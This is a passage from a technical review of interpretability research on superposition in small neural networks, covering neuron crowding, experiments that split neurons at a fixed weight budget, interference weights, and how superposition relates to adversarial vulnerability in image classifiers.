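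The same-sign collisions are a simple example of rejection through interference, in which the weaker feature is pushed out more strongly. The opposite-sign collisions last because the features never occur together, so they don't interfere simultaneously. A reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were switched on independently and often enough. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that their result was sensitive to the assumption that features never occur together. They considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do, but they had not tested how much co-occurrence it would take to change the outcome.

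The L1 penalty may keep two features on the same neuron even when they sometimes occur together. Suppose the second feature has weight −1 on the shared neuron and 0 on a free one. Rotating it by a small angle a towards the free neuron changes its weights to about −1 + a²/2 and a. The penalty rises by about λa, while the overlap with the first feature shrinks by only a²/2. For a small enough rotation, the added penalty outweighs the benefit of less overlap, so gradient descent doesn't start moving the feature, even though giving it its own neuron would reduce the error. This applies to pairs that have already settled, and frequent co-occurrence early in training could still prevent them from forming.

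### When crowding should cause rejection

Whether a crowded neuron drops a code should depend on which inputs occur together. In the Boolean data, false examples are built from parts of several clauses, and these mixtures cause errors in shared neurons. Crowding should lead to rejection when such mixtures are common, the rest of the network doesn't cancel the errors, and other neurons already signal the clause. If any of these conditions fails, a neuron can stay crowded. Sparsity pressure can prolong sharing further by penalizing the first step towards using a free neuron.

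The number of codes on a neuron is also an imperfect measure of crowding. In a formula with K clauses and no shared variables, a single stray causes a false firing with probability (q − 1)/(K − 1) when a neuron with q codes has one for the broken clause. For a neuron with four codes, that is 43% with 8 clauses, 20% with 16 and 5% with 64. If the number of variables stays at 32 and the extra clauses reuse them, the strays still come from the same 28 variables, so the probability does not fall in this way. If interference causes rejection, then at a fixed load rejection should become rarer as the number of variables grows, but not when clauses are added to the same variables.

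## Does giving features more neurons reduce interference?

If crowding causes interference, spreading the same features over more neurons should reduce it. A wider layer normally has more weights too, and extra weights help a network for other reasons, so Kong and colleagues held the number of nonzero weights fixed when they widened small networks in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. Bebchuk and Shavit ran a similar comparison and also counted codes. Because these are interventions, they are stronger evidence than the observed link between load and rejection, but neither team tested whether wider networks reject fewer features from crowded neurons.

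### Splitting a neuron

Kong and colleagues call their method fixed-parameter expansion. They first train a dense network, in which every neuron receives every input. Then they replace each neuron with α sub-neurons and divide its inputs among them, so that each input goes to exactly one. A sub-neuron keeps the trained weights on its own inputs and gets a copy of the original bias and output weights. Copying the output weights increases the total number of weights, so they delete the smallest ones until the total is back where it was. They then train the split network and the original for the same number of further epochs.

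The earlier neuron has weight 1 on the variables of two clauses, A and B, and a bias of −3, so it fires falsely when two variables of each clause are true. Splitting it into one sub-neuron with A's variables and another with B's removes the false firing before any further training. On the same input, each sub-neuron totals 2 − 3 = −1 and stays inactive, while a true clause still activates its own sub-neuron. A random split can destroy the code. If each sub-neuron gets two variables from A and two from B, a true A brings each total only to −1, so neither fires and further training has to rebuild the response.

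The main example has 8 clauses that share no variables, 32 variables in all, and 8 neurons split into 16. The dense network reached 78.7% accuracy, the randomly split one 88.7%, and the one split along clause boundaries 99.4%. Kong and colleagues trained this illustrative case for 1,000 epochs before the split and 1,000 after it. In their wider sweeps, with 25 epochs before the split, 25 after it, and five runs per setting, splits by clause still did best and random splits usually beat the dense network. For a fixed number of clauses, the gains were largest in the narrowest networks.

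Their inputs could cause more interference than those used by Adler and colleagues. A true example had 8 to 12 true variables out of 32, compared with 4 to 6 in the earlier experiments, so each neuron received more stray inputs.

### Counting collisions

To explain why even random splits help, Kong and colleagues count collisions. A neuron covers a clause if it receives all k of the clause's variables, and a collision is one neuron covering two clauses. In a dense network with r neurons and C clauses, every neuron covers every pair, which makes rC(C − 1)/2 collisions. The split network has αr sub-neurons, each with a fraction 1/α of the inputs. A random sub-neuron receives all 2k variables of a given pair with probability of about (1/α)²ᵏ. The expected number of collisions therefore changes by a factor of

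α × (1/α)²ᵏ = α^−(2k−1).

For α = 2 and k = 4, this factor is 1/128. The approximation assumes many variables, and with only 32 the exact factor is about 1/409.

A random split also leaves fewer neurons that cover any one clause, by a factor of about α^−(k−1), or 1/8 here. Kong and colleagues show that every clause keeps at least one covering neuron, except with probability ε, if

r > α^(k−1) ln(C/ε).

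With 8 clauses and ε = 0.1, that takes 8 × ln 80 ≈ 35 neurons. The network in the main example had 8 neurons. At that size, there is a 43% chance that no sub-neuron receives all four variables of a given clause.

The next table compares expected coverage and collisions in the main example, before the researchers delete the surplus weights. It assumes that the split by clause gives each sub-neuron four clauses.

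| Network | Neuron–clause pairs with full coverage | Collisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dense neurons | 64 | 224 | 78.7% |
| 16 sub-neurons, random split | 6.5 | 0.5 | 88.7% |
| 16 sub-neurons, split by clause | 64 | 96 | 99.4% |

The most accurate network has nearly 200 times as many collisions as the randomly split one, so fewer collisions can't fully explain accuracy. Keeping a clause's variables together seems to matter at least as much. The randomly split network probably recognises many clauses by combining neurons that each see part of them. Kong and colleagues note that this network's codes look more broken up across neurons.

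The formula also leaves out partial overlap. It doesn't count a sub-neuron with all of A and three variables of B as a collision, yet any of those three variables can act as a stray when A is the broken clause. The formula counts connections that could carry a code, whether or not training forms one there. And it treats each sub-neuron's inputs as drawn independently, whereas in the experiment the sub-neurons of one neuron never share an input.

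### What happens to the overlap

Kong and colleagues also measured overlap in the trained weights. With 8 neurons and 8 clauses, total capacity (the sum of the features' shares of a dimension) rose from 3.9 in the dense network to 7.0 with splits by clause and 6.8 with random splits, or from 0.49 to about 0.86 per clause. With 32 clauses, the dense network's total was 7.7, close to its ceiling of 8, while the total reached 16.9 with splits by clause and 13.8 with random splits. In the 8-clause case, the average cosine similarity between different neurons' weight vectors fell from 0.29 to 0.15 with splits by clause and 0.17 with random splits.

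Part of this change is automatic. Sub-neurons cut from the same neuron share no inputs, so their cosine similarity is exactly 0. Randomly split sub-neurons from different neurons share only about 1/α of their inputs. A wider layer also has a higher maximum total capacity. More importantly, the two kinds of split are almost equal on both measures for 8 clauses, but their accuracies differ. Lower overlap may therefore explain why both beat the dense network, but not why one beats the other.

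Across networks of different widths, the gain in accuracy correlated strongly with the changes in capacity and cosine similarity. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three quantities depend on the network's original width.

With 8 neurons, the benefit of splitting grew as the number of clauses rose to about 16, then levelled off. Kong and colleagues suggest that the split network eventually becomes crowded too. But when the network learned an embedding in front of the split layer, the benefit stayed roughly level, with random splits adding 4.3 to 7.4 percentage points of accuracy at every number of clauses from 4 to 32. With four clauses, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 92.9%, even though the dense network had two neurons for every clause. A shortage of neurons can't fully explain that gain, though training may still have produced overlapping codes, as it did in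 the networks of Adler and colleagues.

### Image classifiers

In image classification nobody knows the true features, so Kong and colleagues could test only whether splitting helps. They used FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) and two versions of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. Except on FashionMNIST, the classifiers in this table received features computed by CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, instead of raw pixels.

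| Data | Neurons per layer before splitting | Dense | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3 | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 16 | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, five-layer network | 6 | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, five-layer network | 16 | 46.9% | 47.0% |

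The large gains come from networks with only three or four neurons for up to 100 classes, which almost nobody would build. On CIFAR-100, splitting each of 32 neurons into four helped about as much as giving a dense network 20% more weights.

Splitting helped more when there were more classes. With 10 neurons on CIFAR-100, random splits added 0.8 points for 40 classes and 5.9 points for 100. The superposition account predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that splitting gives the output layer more numbers with which to separate the classes, whatever the features are. Three hidden neurons, for example, give it only three numbers to separate 100 classes.

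To imitate the split by clause, Kong and colleagues also grouped inputs that the trained weights treated alike and kept each group together. On the data in the table, this did no better than random splitting, and they suspect that the groups missed the real features. Grouping did help when they trained a convolutional network on raw CIFAR-100 images together with the classifier. With 8 neurons and 512 features per image, the dense version scored 1%, which is chance for 100 classes, while the grouped split reached 42% and the random split 15%. Because the dense network had failed to learn at all, this result is better evidence that splitting can help a stuck network learn than that it reduces interference.

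In a CIFAR-100 network with 8 neurons, earlier splits gave higher final accuracy. This could be because features settle on neurons early, or because an earlier split gives the wider network more of a fixed training budget.

### The same 256 weights on 16 or 32 neurons

Bebchuk and Shavit compared networks in which 256 first-layer weights were spread over different numbers of neurons. Sixteen dense neurons with 16 inputs each use 256 weights, and so do 32 neurons if a mask removes half of the weights on each. They chose one mask at random. For the other, they trained a full 32-neuron network, estimated how much each weight mattered to the loss, and kept the half that mattered most. They then reset those weights to their initial values and retrained. The results are averages over five seeds and three embeddings.

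| Network | First-layer weights | Accuracy | Codes | Codes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 0.707 | 46.3 | 2.9 |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 97.8 | 3.1 |
| 32 neurons, found mask | 256 | 0.767 | 106.9 | 3.3 |
| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 0.771 | 105.5 | 3.3 |

The random mask more than doubled the number of codes but raised accuracy by only 0.029. The found mask raised it by a further 0.031 with just nine more codes, so accuracy depends on more than the number of codes. Similarly, a network that Bebchuk and Shavit pruned after training and didn't retrain had 112 codes but an accuracy of only 0.761.

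The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows that doubling the neurons didn't make them less crowded. A masked neuron still has a weight on essentially every variable in feature space, because the embedding mixes the variables before they reach the mask. Doubling the neurons therefore doubled the number of sites, and about the same share of them became codes, so each clause ended up with twice as many codes. The improvement may come from combining a larger number of noisy readings of each clause, which would reduce the effect of interference on the output without reducing interference at any one neuron.

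The reported figures also allow a rough estimate of how many near-codes were rejected. Near-codes made up 38% of the starting sites in the 16-neuron network and 37% in both masked ones. In the 16-neuron network, 61% of the final codes had started as near-codes, compared with 55% with the random mask and 69% with the found mask. If the formulas had 8 clauses, about 58% of near-codes survived in the 16-neuron network, 56% with the random mask and 78% with the found mask. A different number of clauses would change all three survival rates by the same factor.

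With the random mask, the load per neuron and the rejection rate both stayed about the same, as the crowding account predicts. But the found mask had a slightly higher load and roughly half the rejection rate, so load can't be the only thing that determines whether a near-code survives.

Bebchuk and Shavit also increased the number of clauses in proportion to the number of neurons. Accuracy came close to its maximum at 128 to 256 neurons, even with masks that removed 75% of the first-layer weights. Those networks had more weights in total, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of extra neurons, but it suggests that the ratio of clauses to neurons alone doesn't predict difficulty well.

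### How a mask changes the starting point

The found mask's advantage is visible before retraining begins, because the choice of mask affects how close each site starts to a code. Take the positive neuron from the earlier masking example, with first-layer weights (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3) and the four-variable Hadamard embedding. Two masks that keep the same number of weights can leave it in very different positions:

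| Weights kept | Local vector | Sign defects from 4P |
|---|---|---|
| all four | (1.2, 0.8, 1.0, −0.6) | 1 |
| first and second | (1.1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.1) | 0 |
| second and third | (0.9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.9) | 2 |

The total match between weights w and a sign pattern t is Σ wⱼκⱼ, where κⱼ is the sum of the embedding's entries for weight j, each multiplied by the sign that t requires. A large weight therefore does nothing for a particular clause if its κⱼ is zero, and harms it if κⱼ has the wrong sign.

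At the start, near-codes made up almost the same share of all sites with the random mask (0.370) as with the found mask (0.371). Among the sites that later became codes in each network, however, the share that started as near-codes was 0.546 with the random mask and 0.693 with the found mask. By the odds calculation used earlier for the full network, a near-code was about 2.0 times as likely as a more distant site to become a code with the random mask, and 3.8 times as likely with the found mask.

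Bebchuk and Shavit chose the found mask using the finished weights of a network that began from the same values. This gives the mask an advantage, because the weights it keeps probably pointed in a useful direction from the start. Starting from better weights did little for accuracy. When they reset the weights to the values they had after ten epochs of dense training, instead of to their initial values, the share rose to 0.789, but accuracy was practically unchanged at 0.769.

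### Extra neurons are also extra units

Each additional neuron adds a ReLU and a bias, so a wider network can compute more functions even with the same number of weights. The experiments don't fully control for this. Kong and colleagues' published procedure deletes weights to offset the copied output weights but not the copied biases. Bebchuk and Shavit hold only the number of first-layer weights fixed. With a single output, their 32-neuron networks have 16 more biases and 16 more output weights than their 16-neuron network, or about 11% more parameters in total.

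Separate thresholds are part of how splitting is supposed to work, as in the example with clauses A and B. But the flexibility they add might raise accuracy even if no features interfered.

The best evidence comes from comparing networks with the same number of units. In the main Boolean example, the two kinds of split have the same number of ReLUs, biases and weights, but their accuracies differ by 10.7 points. The random and found masks also match on all three counts and differ by 0.031. So how a network distributes its connections matters even when its size is fixed. This doesn't establish that lighter loads cause the gain, because splitting by clause also keeps each clause's variables together.

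Kong and colleagues ran another control on the CLIP features of CIFAR-100. They copied the neurons as before but gave each copy a random selection of inputs, so copies of the same neuron could share inputs.

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Disjoint inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
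| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

They conclude that the gains do not come from adding neurons alone. This holds for networks with 32 or more neurons, where the gains are under one point. In narrower networks, where splitting helps most, the control gets most or all of the benefit. The control's disadvantage in the wider networks may have little to do with collisions. The collision formula predicts the same reduction for overlapping inputs as for disjoint ones, and with four copies, about a third of the original neuron's inputs would reach none of the control's copies.

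A second control used DropConnect, a training method that removes a different random set of weights at every step and restores them all for testing. Networks trained this way did worse than the ordinary dense network at every width, so random masking during training doesn't explain the gains.

*Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020) tested the role of ReLUs and biases more directly. It trained networks on handwritten digits with 3,970 weights spread over 5 to 640 neurons. With ReLUs, accuracy rose from about 90% to 96.3% at the best width. Without ReLUs, the network was purely linear, and accuracy still rose to 92.7%. Extra non-linear units can't explain the gain in the linear network, but widening it still removes a bottleneck, because five linear neurons pass on only five numbers for ten digits. Wider sparse networks also did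 better, up to a point, when the neurons had ReLUs but no biases.

The effect also held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, Golubeva and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 68.0% to 70.7% by widening it while keeping the number of weights at 11.7 million. A dense network of the same width, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.9%.

Their proposed explanation doesn't mention features. It concerns the network's kernel, a measure of how similarly the untrained network treats two inputs. For n neurons, d inputs and a fraction p of weights kept, the squared distance from the kernel of an infinitely wide network is approximately proportional to

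¼(1/√p − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²).

Widening shrinks the second term, but staying within the weight budget requires more sparsity, which increases the first. For images of 784 pixels and a budget equal to the weights of 8 dense neurons, the best compromise is about 160 neurons with 5% of the weights kept. In the experiment, test error was lowest near the width that minimised this distance. The same pattern of gains that shrink and then reverse could therefore arise without competition between features.

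Added flexibility is also an issue with language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that enlarging a model with a fixed number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but notes that the larger model is "strictly more expressive". Models with the same number of nonzero weights can also differ in the memory and compute they need. *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025) notes that a sparse network must also store which connections it has. Its comparison on handwritten digits found a gap too small to support conclusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that weight-sparse training currently needs substantially more compute than ordinary training.

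The Boolean experiments lack two controls. One would make all the sub-neurons of a neuron share a single trainable bias, to test how much their separate thresholds contribute. The other would keep every clause whole and change only how evenly the clauses are divided among the sub-neurons. With 8 clauses and two sub-neurons per neuron, one network could give each sub-neuron four clauses, while another gave seven to one sub-neuron and always left the same clause alone on the other. Both networks would have the same number of ReLUs, biases and weights, and every clause would have the same coverage. If crowding causes the errors, the lone clause should produce fewer errors than under the even split, and the other seven should produce more.

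## What interference is left after training, and what harm does it do?

Training may remove some features from crowded neurons, but features in the finished networks still share neurons heavily. The remaining interference usually causes small errors on ordinary inputs, but inputs chosen to exploit it can cause much larger ones. Interference also makes trained weights harder to interpret.

### Overlap in the Boolean networks

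Adler and colleagues saw no sign that overlap between codes made training fail, but their measure of overlap may not be very informative about crowding. They counted the positive neurons on which two clauses both have a 4P code, then averaged this count over pairs of clauses that have codes. If two clauses each have c codes placed at random on P positive neurons, they share about c²/P neurons. The table applies this estimate to two of the networks, assuming that half the neurons are positive.

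| Network | Codes per clause | Neurons shared by a pair of clauses | Other clauses' codes on the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons, 4 clauses | 14 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 32 neurons, 32 clauses | 2 | 0.25 | 3.9 |

Pairs of clauses overlap far less in the second network, but each code shares its neuron with three times as many others. The first network learns its task, while the second is at the point where errors begin. So a low average overlap between pairs doesn't rule out crowding as a cause of the errors.

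The trained weights also limit the damage. In networks with few clauses, positive neurons have four negative weights on a clause (4N) more often than expected by chance. If a neuron has a 4P code for clause A and a 4N pattern for clause B, a stray variable from B lowers the neuron's total, so it can't make the neuron fire falsely. The surplus disappears at around 30 clauses, when there is less room for 4N patterns.

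Shared neurons may also get smaller weights. Adler and colleagues trained a network on two clauses, each with one negated variable. The code for the first clause used neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the code for the second used neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5. The second clause had smaller weights on neurons 1 and 3, which both codes used.

### A code with an even load

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a finished code more completely. Its 50-neuron network applies a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Each input is zero 98% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, so two are active on average. The hidden neurons have a ReLU but no bias, and the outputs have neither.

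After training, the first-layer weights form two separate clusters. A feature has weights of about 0.34 on the five to seven neurons in its code and about −0.02 on the rest. A positive input therefore activates the neurons in its feature's code and leaves the rest at zero. With 10 to 12 features on each neuron, two features share about 0.55 neurons on average, so many pairs share none.

The codeword swap test described earlier showed that the choice of neurons identifies the feature. To find out what makes a good choice, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained code with designed ones. Each design had only three adjustable numbers: a weight for neurons in a code, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output layer. Some designs put the same number of features on every neuron. Others reduced the overlaps by swapping connections between codes, without changing how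 many features each neuron had.

| Code | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| random, five neurons per feature | 1.90 |
| even load, five neurons per feature | 1.67 |
| random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| even load, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| the trained network's own code, with the same three numbers | 1.13 |

Evening out the load lowered the loss, reducing the overlaps lowered it more, and doing both brought it to the trained code's loss. Unlike the Boolean study of rejection, this experiment varied load directly. It shows that an uneven load raises the loss, but because it used finished codes, it doesn't show how training avoids an uneven load.

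The trained network also has smaller code weights on neurons that serve more features (correlation −0.82). The smaller weights seem to compensate for load, but something else must also affect weight size, because when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted individual weights to a designed code with an exactly even load, the weights varied almost as much as in the trained network.

### Why the outputs shrink and the loss matters

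Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the network's reduced output slope of 0.81 to leakage, in which an active feature also raises the outputs of inactive features that share its neurons. Shrinking every output also shrinks these errors.

A short calculation shows why this is worthwhile, and why an L⁴ loss, the average fourth power of the error, produces a different network from the usual squared error, L². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives a lower limit on leakage for any linear readout. If F features share d dimensions and each reading responds with strength 1 to its own feature, the average squared leak from one feature to another is at least

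(F − d)/(d(F − 1)).

For 100 features in 50 dimensions this is 1/99, so a typical leak is about 0.1. Suppose every leak has this size, one feature is active at strength 1, and the output layer multiplies everything by s. The active feature's output is then wrong by 1 − s, and each of the other 99 outputs is wrong by about 0.1s.

| Loss | Error from sharing | Best s | Lowest error from sharing | Average error from dropping half the features |
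|---|---|---|---|---|
| L² | (1 − s)² + s² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L⁴ | (1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99 | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.5 |

The predicted slope of 0.82 is close to the measured 0.81, although the calculation treats the network as linear and ignores inputs with several active features. With full-size outputs, the L⁴ error would be 0.010, all of it from leakage. Shrinking the outputs nearly halves that error.

Under L², sharing and dropping give the same loss in this idealised case, and any extra error from sharing ReLUs would make dropping better. This is consistent with the L² network computing half the features and ignoring the rest. For any exponent above 2, the same calculation favours sharing, because 99 small errors add less to the loss than one large one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and with each one the network spread the error evenly over the features.

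In the two-feature example earlier, sharing a neuron gave a lower squared error because a ReLU on the outputs removed the false readings. This network has no ReLU on its outputs, so the false readings remain no matter how rare the features are.

### How close trained codes come to the minimum

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* tested whether trained codes approach the theoretical minimum for leakage, using 400 small networks that differed in loss, width, number of features and sparsity. For networks with twice as many features as neurons, the next table gives the leakage under each code's best linear readout, divided by that minimum.

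| Hidden neurons | Trained with L⁴ | Trained with L² | Untrained random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0006 | 18.6 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 1.0003 | 25.0 | 1.0099 |
| 200 | 1.0002 | 29.9 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 1.0001 | 32.3 | 1.0025 |

The L⁴ codes are almost exactly at the minimum, but random codes are within 2% of it. Both are close because the ratio depends only on how evenly the features divide the dimensions. Each feature i has a leverage hᵢ between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to d, the number of dimensions. With twice as many features as dimensions, the ratio is the average of 1/hᵢ, minus 1. If every leverage is 0.5, the ratio is 1. If half are 0.97 and half are 0.03, as when a network nearly drops half its features, the ratio is about 16.

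Even a useless code can reach the minimum average leakage. If features 1 to 50 are assigned one neuron each, and features 51 to 100 are assigned the same neurons in the same order, every leverage is 0.5, but no decoder can tell feature 1 from feature 51. Low average leakage is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a good code.

A stricter measure is the largest number of features that can be active together while a linear rule with a threshold is still guaranteed to detect every one of them. With 50 neurons, this limit was four for L⁴ codes and three for random ones. With 400 neurons, it was ten and eight. The L² codes failed as soon as two features were active. Freezing a random code and training only the output layer left the limit near that of an untrained network, so the L⁴ codes' advantage comes from the arrangement of the code.

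The L⁴ advantage over random codes, calculated before rounding to whole features, shrank from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have needed more. The measure also describes the worst case for features that are either on or off, but the networks trained on graded values.

### Interference weights

When features overlap, the network gains connections that serve no purpose in its task. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using the reconstruction network described earlier, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). They treated it as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the virtual weight from feature j to feature i, which is the combined effect of all paths between them.

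For three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, WᵀW has three entries of 1 and six of −½. The 1s reproduce the features, and the −½s are interference weights. These interference weights make each feature suppress the other two, and they exist only because three features must fit into two dimensions.

The main example represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. W contains 2,000 numbers, but there are 10,000 virtual weights, and the intended circuit uses only 100 of them. The formula for minimum leakage implies that the other 9,900 have a typical size of at least 0.2 if the network reads every feature at full strength.

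One way to define interference weights is to compare each virtual weight with the value it would ideally have if features didn't have to share dimensions, and call the difference interference. Another is to delete each virtual weight in turn and count it as interference if the loss doesn't rise. The two definitions can disagree, for example when overlap between features has made a useful weight smaller than it should be.

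When Olah and colleagues trained the same toy network from two random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer language model, in the weights from features to output tokens. The similarity is suggestive, but they stopped the toy network's training early because this made it look more like the language model.

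In the simplest toy network, one could remove the interference by discarding the small weights. In the language model, however, the useful and interference weights of a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit, in which features also had to affect one another. But they found no setting in which the toy network still resembled the language model after training to convergence.

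Interference makes it hard to read a network's circuits from its weights. Even with a perfect list of features, most of the connections between them may be interference. Testing every connection by deleting it is impractical in a large network, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. A million features have a trillion of these connections, called virtual weights. Olah and colleagues therefore tried indicators that need less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These looked more promising for keeping the weights that mattered most to the loss than for finding every useful weight.

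Another approach is to trace only the connections that matter for one input, which leaves out most interference weights but explains only that input. An analysis that removes interference weights describes a network with less interference than the one that runs. Olah and colleagues lean towards thinking that analyses of a model's alignment can ignore these weights, but they say this needs scrutiny and describe their whole note as preliminary.

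In one experiment, the network had two sets of features that never occurred together, and some of the weights between the sets were very large and negative. These weights do no harm on the training data, but an unusual input that activated both sets would produce some of the strongest interference in the network.

### Inputs chosen to cause interference

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network makes a mistake. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable to these alterations as features became sparser, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They conjectured a connection with superposition but hesitated to say how much it mattered in practice, because other theories also explain adversarial examples.

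An attack could exploit the overlaps between feature directions. Suppose that 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly and each has a direction of length 1. For any one feature, the squared overlaps with all 100 directions, including its own, add up to 100/20 = 5. A change of length r to the feature values can therefore shift that feature's reading by up to √5 × r, or about 2.2r, before the bias and the ReLU. A random change of the same length typically shifts it by about 0.22r. If every feature had its own dimension, the largest possible shift would be r.

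The most damaging alteration changes every overlapping feature slightly, each in the direction that adds to the error. Sparse training data almost never contain this pattern, so training does little to make the network robust to it. A bias that filters out ordinary interference can therefore fail to filter out the interference this alteration causes.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to input changes 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

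They then used adversarial training, in which half of the loss came from altered inputs. The resulting networks were less vulnerable than ordinary networks, had fewer features per dimension, and had about half the average interference between features. The first experiment changed the data along with the amount of superposition, which makes their effects hard to separate. The second compared networks trained on the same kind of data, but adversarial training could also have improved robustness in ways other than reducing superposition. Some of its networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

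Attacks that work on one network often work on another. Superposition could explain this only if the networks arrange their features in similar ways. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, correlations in the data can cause this similarity.

### Counting effective features

The true features of an image classifier are unknown, so researchers have to estimate its superposition. Most methods begin with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and found that the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust versions more accurately. They took this as a sign of less superposition, since fewer features should be easier to rebuild. This evidence is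 indirect because activity could become easier to rebuild for other reasons.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the autoencoder's output into a count. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and the amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. On two neurons, the superposition would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

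In 100 toy networks with known features, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with a count taken directly from the weights. The estimate depends on the autoencoder's settings, and when the sparsity penalty was too weak, it kept rising as the list of directions grew. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing networks measured in the same way, not for absolute counts.

The measure also differs from polysemanticity. Eight features on 16 neurons can score at most 0.5, even if their codes overlap as heavily as those in the Boolean networks. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature then needs spare copies on several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, neurons can become more polysemantic while superposition falls.

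### Does robustness reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of several sizes and found changes in both directions:

| Network and task | Change in effective features under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| two classes | up to twice as many |
| ten classes | up to 60% fewer |
| one hidden layer with 8 neurons | fewer, for every task |
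| one hidden layer with 512 neurons | more, even for ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | up to four times as many |

When they narrowed ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the increase in the late layers disappeared. They conclude that a network adds features that help it resist attacks if it has spare capacity, and drops features if it is short of capacity.

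Some networks were exceptions to this pattern, gaining features under mild adversarial training but losing them under stronger training. The measurements also combine ordinary inputs with attacked ones, and networks trained against stronger attacks were also measured on stronger attacks, so some of the change may come from the inputs rather than the network.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping non-robust features, which are useful on ordinary data but easy to disrupt. This leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

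To test this, Elimadi used the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

The result is clean partly because the strong features were chosen to be much larger than the weak ones. At the highest sparsity level, about three strong features are active at a time, with values near 5.7, so the average input has a length of roughly 9. An attack a tenth as long is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take, so it can easily erase or reverse that feature, and the network can hardly preserve it. The difference between robust and non-robust features is probably less extreme in real data.

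Elimadi also reports that dropped features had more harmful overlaps than retained ones, but this evidence is harder to interpret. The published formula compares neurons instead of features. Dropped features also have weights close to zero, so their directions may be mostly noise. The experiments cover only sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90, chosen because adversarial training consistently dropped more features in that range.

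The two studies agree about networks that are short of capacity. Elimadi's network is one of these, with 100 features for 20 dimensions, and it loses features as Bereska and colleagues would predict. The studies conflict over whether this holds generally. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, wide networks became more robust while their effective features increased, so robustness doesn't always require less superposition. Elimadi's toy network could not have shown an increase beyond its 100 given features, whereas an image classifier can learn new ones.

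The studies also measure different things. If ordinary training keeps all 100 of Elimadi's features and adversarial training keeps only the 30 strong ones, the number of features falls by 70%. But the number of effective features found by an ideal autoencoder would fall by only 27%, from about 41 to 30, because the weak features contribute little of the activity. A network that dropped many weak features and added a few strong ones could therefore have fewer features by one measure and more by the other.

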